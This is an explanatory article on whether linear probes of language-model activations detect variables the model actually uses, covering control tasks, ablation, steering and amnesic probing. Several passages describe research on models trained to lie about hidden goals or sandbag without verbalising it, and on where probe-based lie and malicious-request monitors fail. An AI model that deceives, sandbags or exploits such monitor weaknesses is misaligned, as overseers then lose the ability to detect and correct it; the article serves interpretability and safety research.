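# Does a Linear Probe Read a Variable the Model Uses, or Only Track What the Model Does?

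## What is a linear probe, and what could its readout be measuring?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input or behaviour. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. With language models, the property might be whether a noun is singular or plural, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is lying. The method dates from the mid-2010s, when several groups trained classifiers on word vectors and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the same idea for image-recognition networks (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). By 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell were training classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones.

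Probes take little compute to run, and they offer a way to examine a model without relying on the truth of its statements. This makes them attractive as lie detectors, and some researchers hope to use them to check whether a model has internalised a value. But an accurate probe may be reading a variable that drives the model's behaviour or something that merely accompanies it. In the second case, the probe can lose its accuracy as soon as what it reads and the behaviour stop occurring together.

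### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

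The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions in the space. Whatever a layer writes to the stream stays there until a later layer deletes it, so a probe can find information long after the model has stopped using it.

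A researcher collects activations by running the frozen model on a text and saving the vector at a chosen layer and token. This section uses a probe for truth as its example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple, unambiguous statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and ran them through the LLaMA-2 models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they saved the layer 15 vector over the full stop that ends the sentence. The choice of token matters because vectors over the last word sometimes clustered by word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

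### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe turns the saved vector h into one number:

readout = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. If h had only two coordinates, (2, −1), with w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.3, the readout would be 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. Geometrically, w gives a direction, and the readout measures how far the activation lies along it.

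The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. It converts the readout into a probability of "true", p = 1/(1 + e^(−readout)), and adjusts w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the training set. The loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method that needs no optimisation, setting w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. For a graded property, such as how much a model favours a task, linear regression replaces logistic regression.

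A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, with 784 examples and 2,048 coordinates. Plain logistic regression would overfit badly on this data, so the pipeline first compresses the activations to 16 directions.

 

The basic safeguard is to score the probe only on examples that played no part in its training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80 percent of each dataset and tested on the rest. A random split is a mild test, because the held-out statements share the template of the training statements. A harder test uses a different kind of statement. In the larger models, Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and its reverse) correctly labelled more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Villuri, Shaik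 and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained on 29 logical proof structures at a time and tested on the thirtieth. They also chose the probe's layer using only the training structures, since picking the best layer on the test data inflates the score.

Many studies report the score as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher readout than a random false one. Suppose two true statements get readouts of 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.9 and −1.3. Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. Because only the order counts, the constant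 b has no effect on AUROC. A probe with a perfect AUROC can therefore still misclassify half its examples if its threshold is in the wrong place.

### Five explanations of an accurate probe

Suppose the truth probe scores well on held-out statements, and the model usually labels the same statements correctly when asked. At least five causal diagrams fit those facts. In each diagram, an arrow means "causes".

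| Explanation | Causal diagram for the truth probe |
|---|---|
| Used variable | Statement → truth variable → model's answer. The probe reads the truth variable. |
| By-product | Statement → recalled fact → model's answer, and also recalled fact → trace. The probe reads the trace, which has no arrow to the answer. |
| Input property | Statement → feature of the wording. The probe reads that feature, which matches truth only because of the choice of statements. |
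| Output-tracking | Some internal state → coming answer → printed answer. The probe reads the coming answer, or one already in the text. |
| Probe-built pattern | Statement → many separate features. The probe's weights combine them into a prediction that the model itself never forms. |

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a model trained to predict text might have a truth variable to use. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, then separating the two helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy transformer first memorised individual facts. Over a longer stretch of training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. This makes it plausible that a model uses a truth variable, but it can't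 show whether a particular probe has found that variable.

By-products are also plausible because information persists across layers in the residual stream. Recalling that Chicago is in the United States might lead the model to answer FALSE and also produce a mismatch signal that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property therefore couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

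A truth probe may instead be reading a sentence's wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in early layers, truth probes mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction whose readout flips under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with about 0.1 for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. A probe could also be measuring how plausible the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of their city statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Probes that they trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely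 statements were often false, which is good evidence that their truth probes were reading more than plausibility.

Comparing a probe with a classifier trained on the text alone is an easy way to check whether the probe detects more than the text itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both this classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, probes beat the text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned and substantially afterwards. A stricter test compares two models on the same words. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models so that an identical denial of a hidden goal was a lie from one and honest from the other. Their probe, a small transformer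 rather than a linear probe, distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, which the visible text cannot explain.

Output-tracking is harder to rule out, because a model about to write an answer must hold the information needed to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing through puzzles with several candidate answers. They examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. A small probe identified the candidate about to appear with 96.6 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 23.4 percent. A probe for the final answer, using the same activations, reached only 22.1 percent, against a baseline of 18.6 percent. But with a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate.

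A probe's training labels can fail to distinguish the truth from the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. When applied to rival conversations in a model that always deceived rivals, this probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit.

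Finally, the probe may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the model. Belinkov describes two controls. One trains the probe on random labels, which it can fit only by memorising. The other trains it on a network with random weights, from which probes can still extract a surprising amount. Linear probes are less prone to memorising than more complex ones, and their simplicity limits what they can compute. Take two yes-or-no features, "the city is in Europe" and "the country is in Europe". For the statement "the city is in the country" to be true, the two must agree, and no weighted sum of them can separate agreement from disagreement. If a linear probe succeeds, the network has already made a comparison. But real activations contain thousands of features, including many partial combinations, and a weighted sum of those can predict truth without matching any single variable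 that the model computes.

### Which explanations can hold together

The used-variable and by-product explanations cannot both be true of the same variable and behaviour, though a trace that plays no part in a TRUE-or-FALSE answer might still affect the model's tone. Most other pairs of explanations can be true together. The model may use a feature of the wording, such as negation, in which case the probe has found a causal variable but its label is wrong. The model may also use every ingredient of a probe-built pattern without using their sum. And because w is a single direction fitted to whatever helps predict the labels, one readout can mix several of these sources.

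The most important overlap is between variables the model uses and variables that track its output. For example, Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether conclusions followed from premises, and computed the margin between its scores for YES and NO. This margin is a linear readout of the final activation, where w is the difference between the vectors that score the two words. When the model must choose between YES and NO, the sign of the margin determines the answer, so the margin is causally used and also tracks the output by construction. It also carries information about validity, ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin fell on the YES side of the threshold, so the model answered YES all 1,200 times.

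For a variable like this, the probe both reads a cause of the output and tracks the output, so it is more useful to ask what the variable represents. Researchers can test this by reversing the question so that the correct answer for a valid conclusion is NO. A variable that represents validity should keep its sign, while one that represents the answer the model is about to give should change sign.

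### Harding's criteria for representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has set out what it would take for a pattern of activations to represent a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria, all relative to a particular task:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform the task.
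- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a given input.

A probe tests Information directly. The mutual information between the property Z and the activations h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so I(Z; h) is at least H(Z) minus that loss, which can be estimated on unseen examples.

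Showing that a model uses information about truth requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes that information and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the model uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the way we would expect from losing it. A model that labels statements TRUE or FALSE should become unsure which to choose. If it starts producing unrelated words, the intervention has probably damaged something else. Showing that the model misrepresents a statement requires correcting the information instead of removing it. If the model labels "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE because its activation misrepresents the statement, correcting the activation should change the answer to FALSE. A wrong readout is not enough to show misrepresentation, because the mistake might be the probe's.

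Philosophers dispute the last criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it and objects to tying representation to a single task. The difference between Information and Use matters more for interpreting a probe. A probe score alone tests only Information, and only for the inputs the researchers chose. If every true sentence in a dataset is affirmative and every false one is negated, activations that register only the word "not" would pass the Information test.

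## How can a probe be accurate if the model does not use what it reads?

A probe is trained only to predict the labels. When an activation contains several signals that correlate with the label, the probe gives the most weight to the cleanest one, whether or not any later layer reads it.

### Two coordinates, only one of them used

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and both coordinates equal the label plus independent, normally distributed noise. The noise has variance 1 in u and 0.01 in v, so v tracks the label much more closely. The model's output is 2u, so v has no effect on it.

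With noise like this, the most accurate linear probe weights each coordinate by the gap between its two class averages, divided by its noise variance. The gap is 2 for both coordinates, so the weights are in the ratio 1/1 to 1/0.01:

readout = u + 100v

The readout averages 101 for positive examples and −101 for negative ones. Its standard deviation within each class is √(1² × 1 + 100² × 0.01) = √101, or about 10. The probe makes a mistake only if noise shifts the readout by more than about ten standard deviations, so it is almost perfectly accurate.

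The probe's readout is also almost insensitive to u. Among examples with the same label, u accounts for about 1 percent of the readout's variance. In about 16 percent of examples, noise gives u the opposite sign to the label, so the model's output has the wrong sign while the readout still has the right one.

Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is about (0.01, 1), so pushing the activation 4 units along it raises u by 0.04 and the output by about 0.08. A 4-unit push along u raises the output by 8, but it moves the probe's readout by only 4, while the gap between the two class averages is 202.

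Two less accurate probes have far more effect on the output. One uses the difference between the class averages as its direction, and the other reads u alone.

| Probe | Weights on u and v | Accuracy | Change in output from a 4-unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 100 | above 99.99% | 0.08 |
| Difference of averages | 1 and 1 | 97.7% | 5.7 |
| u alone | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 8 |

If the noise variances were swapped, the most accurate probe would read the coordinate that the model uses, because probe training selects the least noisy signal whether or not the model uses it. So high accuracy isn't evidence against use either.

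A model might ignore the cleaner signal, v, because a layer writes it to the residual stream too late to affect the answer. Another possible reason is that nobody trained the model to predict the probe's label. Suppose the label is whether a statement is true, and u is the model's inclination to answer TRUE. The "noise" in u then consists of the model's own mistakes. Someone predicting the model's behaviour needs to know about these mistakes, but a probe trained on the truth learns to discount them. Training the probe on the model's output would avoid this problem here, because regressing the output on both coordinates gives weights of 2 on u and 0 on v. But the result would be an output-tracking probe, which couldn't show that u represents truth.

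In this deliberately extreme example, the most accurate direction and the difference of averages have a cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of averages in a Llama model and a Qwen model. The similarity for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen, and for honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80. The lowest value occurred where the two classes overlapped more. Even close agreement between the two methods would not show that the model uses the direction, since both give weight to v.

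### The same problem in brains and language models

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed an example with two channels, only one of which carries information about the condition. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice as much weight as the informative one, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the classifier can use one to cancel some of the noise in the other. This raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

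Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which converts them into a measure of how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For the two-coordinate probe, this turns weights of 1 and 100 into equal values, which is correct because u and v respond equally to the label. But the equal values don't show which coordinate drives the output.

A probe may also give weight to a signal that doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose a concept's own features already separate the two classes perfectly, but another feature also happens to separate the examples nearest the boundary. Training then gives that other feature some weight, because this moves the boundary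 further from those examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google. They asked it about real entities and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000. But when they pushed activations along the difference between the average activations for the two groups, the model refused less often and made up more answers. A second direction, which they built from words typical of cautious and confident replies, also separated the entities almost perfectly. It lay about 83 degrees from the first, so near-perfect detection doesn't identify a unique direction.

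Both directions were also nearly perpendicular to the one the researchers used to produce refusals. That angle is limited evidence, because unrelated directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle does not predict which behaviours a direction can steer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features for a more direct comparison and found only weak overlap between the features a probe weights most and those that most affect the model's True/False answer.

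### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label control to measure how much of a task a probe learns for itself. They tested it on ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used.

Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and attached it to each occurrence of that word, whatever the context. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

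selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was about as accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. It also tended to mislabel singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun, which would mean that the probe had built the pattern itself.

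Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input, so its slightly higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify the word there.

Control tasks have their own weaknesses. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control a fairly trivial task where the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. Belinkov's 2022 review of probing adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences. A truth probe usually sees each statement once, so it has no repeated items whose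 labels it could memorise.

Researchers can adapt the method to test for the shortcut a particular probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

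A good result on a control task makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy. Comparing the model with a randomly initialised network shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture rather than from what the model learned. Neither check tests whether the model uses the information. The two-coordinate probe would easily pass the control-task check. With only two weights, it cannot memorise random labels for thousands of examples, so its control accuracy would be about 50 percent and its selectivity about 50 points, the most that a balanced two-way label normally allows.

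Belinkov traces this limitation to how researchers build probes. They train the model on one task, freeze it, and then train the probe on a different task, so the probe's score never involves the model's original task. Studies that did relate probe results to the model's behavior on its original task had mixed results. Lovering and colleagues found that the more easily a property could be extracted, the more consistent the model's predictions were with it. But in amnesic probing, which deletes what a probe reads, removing easily readable information did not always hurt the model's performance much.

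### How much comes from the text?

For a language model, the clearest signal is often in the text it reads or writes. Researchers who want examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may use a system prompt to tell the model to underperform, and the model may then mention the plan in its written reasoning. A probe trained on those activations can learn to detect the instruction or the mention of the plan.

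*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether probes depend on text that gives the behaviour away. The researchers studied sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In each setting, they filtered out revealing tokens, such as those in system prompts and written reasoning, as is already standard when evaluating monitors that read a model's output. Where the probes had relied on such tokens, their AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

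The researchers then trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, probes for bias scored an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. Probes for sandbagging scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation.

This is strong evidence that the original scores overstated what the probes could detect, but it doesn't show what the model organisms represented internally. A model trained to give wrong answers may have no internal variable for "I am underperforming", in which case there was nothing for the probe to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes had a median AUROC of about 0.91 across eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, but only 0.63 on one trained to sandbag in mathematics. The score rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the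 behaviour. They suspect that without the example, the model doesn't believe it has the goal. But the example is also textual evidence of the behaviour, so the probe may have scored higher by responding to the text.

Probes for malicious requests show the same dependence on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested them on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and found that they flagged 40 to 80 percent of the questions as malicious. In one model, a probe on the first layer scored 94.2 percent on familiar data, close to the 99.7 percent scored by a probe in the middle of the network. The model has done very little processing by the first layer, so most of that probe's accuracy must come from features close to the words. On unfamiliar data, the first-layer probe scored 24.0 percent and the middle-layer probe 38.4 percent.

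When *The Illusion of Intent* removed the most predictive words, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means they ranked most malicious prompts below benign ones.

Other results suggest that probes can read more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what kinds of capability a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probe on a Llama model fell from 94 to 60 percent accuracy, while three classifiers that used only the text fell from about 85 percent to between 36 and 39. The probe evidently depended partly on wording, but it also used something that the text classifiers missed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of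 that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Probes for preferences need comparable baselines built from the text alone.

Sometimes the dataset makes it impossible to tell what a probe reads. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three benchmarks. A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. They then used regression to remove whatever in the activations could be linearly predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, about chance.

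Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected format. But each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark necessarily removed information about the type. The probe's accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model represented reasoning perfectly. The result shows only that the original 100 percent accuracy was uninformative.

One solution is to vary the two properties separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using a two-by-two dataset that partly separated context from prompt format. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

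### Predicting activations from features

An ordinary probe is a decoder, which predicts a property from the activations. An encoding probe does the reverse and predicts the activations from a list of properties, which can help separate properties that are correlated but not identical. Because it is fitted to all the variation in the activations, including variation a decoder could ignore, it can measure how much each property explains. Encoding models are well established in neuroscience, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommended using them alongside decoders.

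Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied the method to models of speech and text. They fitted a linear regression from a full set of features to the activations and scored it by the unexplained variance:

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

A UV of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a UV of 1 means the features explain nothing. They then removed one group of features, refitted the regression, and recorded how much UV rose. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

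This separates correlated properties. For example, suppose a coordinate records exactly how plausible a statement is, and plausibility has a correlation of 0.85 with truth. A decoder for truth would do well on this coordinate, explaining 0.85² = 72 percent of the variance in truth. An encoding probe given both properties would reconstruct the coordinate perfectly. Removing truth from its inputs would leave UV at 0, while removing plausibility would raise it to 0.28, so we would attribute the coordinate entirely to plausibility.

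In the basic version of wav2vec2, a speech model, decoders identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, averaged across classes. But in the encoding probe, phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity at every layer. In a version trained to identify speakers, a decoder could still recover speech sounds from the top layers with some success, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there. Without speaker identity, the unexplained variance (UV) was close to 1.

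The method also addressed an old question about syntax. Many words nearly always play the same grammatical role, so a decoder for grammar may just be recognising words. Shen and colleagues found that removing syntactic features raised UV in both the text model BERT and the speech models, even when features describing the words were still present. So the activations contained syntactic information beyond word identity, at least as measured by the word features.

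Comparing groups of features can mislead, because a group with more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed their 100-number word features to 25 numbers, the features kept only 57 percent of their measured contribution. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of the same features across different models more. The method also can't separate properties that always occur together. In the three-benchmark dataset, removing either the benchmark or the type of reasoning would leave UV unchanged, because the other would provide the same information.

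Like a decoder, an encoding probe only observes the model. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that even when a brain signal is relevant in both encoding and decoding, it may be only an indirect effect of the stimulus. In the two-coordinate example, an encoding probe would give the label a coefficient of 1 for both u and v. These coefficients would be the same if the model's output were 2v.

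## What can steering, ablation and patching establish?

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and record what happens to the output. In the two-coordinate example, changing each coordinate separately would show that u drives the output and v doesn't. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and researchers don't know in advance which directions drive the output, so they intervene along a candidate direction, often the one the probe uses.

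### Three ways to change an activation

In the formulas below, h is the activation at one layer and token, h′ is the changed activation that later layers receive, and d is a direction of length 1. The dot product d·h measures how far h lies along d.

Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction:

h′ = h + αd

The researcher picks a strength α, adds αd at some or all tokens, and compares the text the model generates with what it generates when α is 0.

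Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Subtracting the component along d makes d·h′ equal 0 for every input, so later layers can't distinguish inputs by their position along d. A researcher can remove a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions by subtracting the component along each one. If activations normally lie far from zero along d, zero is an unusual value, so replacing the component with its average is safer.

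An interchange intervention needs two inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the base. The researcher runs the model on the source, saves an activation, and puts it in the same place during a run on the base. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries information about the landmark's location. A narrower version swaps only the component along d and leaves the rest of the base activation alone:

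h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base)d

In the two-coordinate example, the model outputs −2 for a base of (−1, −1) and 2 for a source of (1, 1). Swapping along the most accurate probe's direction, roughly (0.01, 1), changes the base to (−0.98, 1.02) and the output to −1.96, only 1 percent of the way to the source's output. Swapping along the difference of averages changes the output all the way to 2. Ablating the difference of averages from the source lowers the output from 2 to 0, while ablating the accurate probe's direction lowers it only to 1.98.

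The interventions correctly rule out the accurate probe. But a direction that weights u and v equally passes the same tests, even though v has no effect on the output. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, but not that the model uses everything the direction contains.

### Sufficiency and necessity

| Intervention | If behaviour changes as predicted | If nothing changes |
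|---|---|---|
| Steering | A push of this size is sufficient to change the behaviour. | The push was not sufficient. It may have been too small, or at the wrong layer or token. |
| Ablation | The behaviour needs something that the removal deleted. | The model can manage without this direction, perhaps because it holds the information elsewhere. |
| Interchange | The swapped component is sufficient to carry the predicted change from one input to the other. | The swapped component is not sufficient. Other directions or tokens may carry the difference. |

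Steering provides the weakest evidence about normal use, because it can give an activation values it never takes otherwise. In the two-coordinate example, raising the output from −2 to 0 requires a push of 100 units along the accurate probe's direction. The class averages are only about 2 units apart along that direction, so the push is about fifty times the natural difference. Interchange reduces this problem by using values that real inputs produce, but combining a component from the source input with the rest of the base input's activation may still give an activation that no real input produces.

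A direction can be sufficient to change a model's answer without being necessary for producing it. If the model stores a statement's truth in two places and can answer from either, steering one copy may change the answer even though ablating that copy has no effect. A direction can also be necessary without representing the property in question. For example, removing a signal that marks the input as a question might ruin a model's TRUE-or-FALSE answers, even though the signal is the same for true and false statements.

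Steering along one direction shows that it contributes to the output, and erasing it tests whether the output depends on it, but neither test shows how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. Only a search over subspaces of different sizes puts a bound on that number. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes this point about directions that predict whether a model's answers are correct. In the five models tested, five dimensions or fewer were enough.

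### Controls

Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. This is a weak control, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, and natural activations may vary little along it. In ablation, removing the same number of random directions doesn't ensure an equally large change to the activation. Stronger controls use directions that account for as much of the activation as the target direction does, or directions from probes for unrelated properties.

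Testing several values of α shows whether the effect grows steadily with α, reverses when α is negative, and appears within the range of natural activations. Researchers also need to check that the output is still coherent, because a model may stop lying only because it produces gibberish. The effect must also match the prediction. Galeone and colleagues' direction for invented entities fails this test, since steering along it made refusals rarer.

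Ablation should also be complete, so that a newly trained probe can't recover the property, and selective, so that other information survives. Removing more directions makes the ablation more complete but less selective.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They removed such information from the internal representations of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, removing part-of-speech information should make its predictions worse.

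Projecting out one probe's directions usually leaves others from which a new probe can recover the property. "Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) therefore trains a linear classifier, projects out its directions, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. The paper applies this removal to BERT's final representation, just before the step that predicts the word.

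The first control removed the same number of random directions. The second gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing that label is enough to explain the drop. In this experiment the words were visible in the input, and BERT predicted about 94 percent of them correctly with nothing removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after targeted removal |
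|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the labels were restored. Probes could also easily read where a phrase starts, but removing that information did not lower the model's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

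The dependency result is much harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Giving the dependency labels back raised accuracy only to 73.8 percent, so the procedure had deleted more than grammatical dependency. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on masked words, targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7 percent, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

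Selectivity is a general problem for removal based on probes. If a probe gives weight to an accompanying feature, as in Kumar and colleagues' proof, projecting out the probe's direction also removes some of that feature. Restoring the label helps detect this, but the retrained prediction step may learn a new way to use the label, so the recovery doesn't prove that BERT originally used it that way.

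The null result for phrase boundaries applies to only one layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

### How later layers can restore a removed signal

Another problem is that later layers can restore a signal removed from an early or middle layer. Suppose an attention head at layer 10 writes a truth signal that layer 15 turns into an answer. A second head, at layer 12, can compute the same signal but adds little while the first is working. If a researcher removes the signal after layer 10, the second head writes its own version and layer 15 produces the usual answer. Removing either head's contribution alone might therefore change nothing, even though removing both would destroy the behaviour.

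Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found such backup behaviour in large language models, where normally dormant components became active after an ablation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) connects this to what philosophers of causation call preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before another can.

A model can restore removed information without a specialised backup. Attention moves information between tokens, so a later layer can copy the information from an earlier token whose activation the researcher didn't change. The later layer can also rebuild it from other directions at the edited token.

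A researcher can check whether later layers restore an ablated property by training new probes on them. If the property becomes readable again, a null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The researcher can then repeat the ablation at every later layer, or fix the outputs of later components at their values from a normal run so that they can't respond to the loss. Elazar and colleagues' main test avoids the problem because no transformer layers follow the one they changed.

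### Learning which subspace to swap

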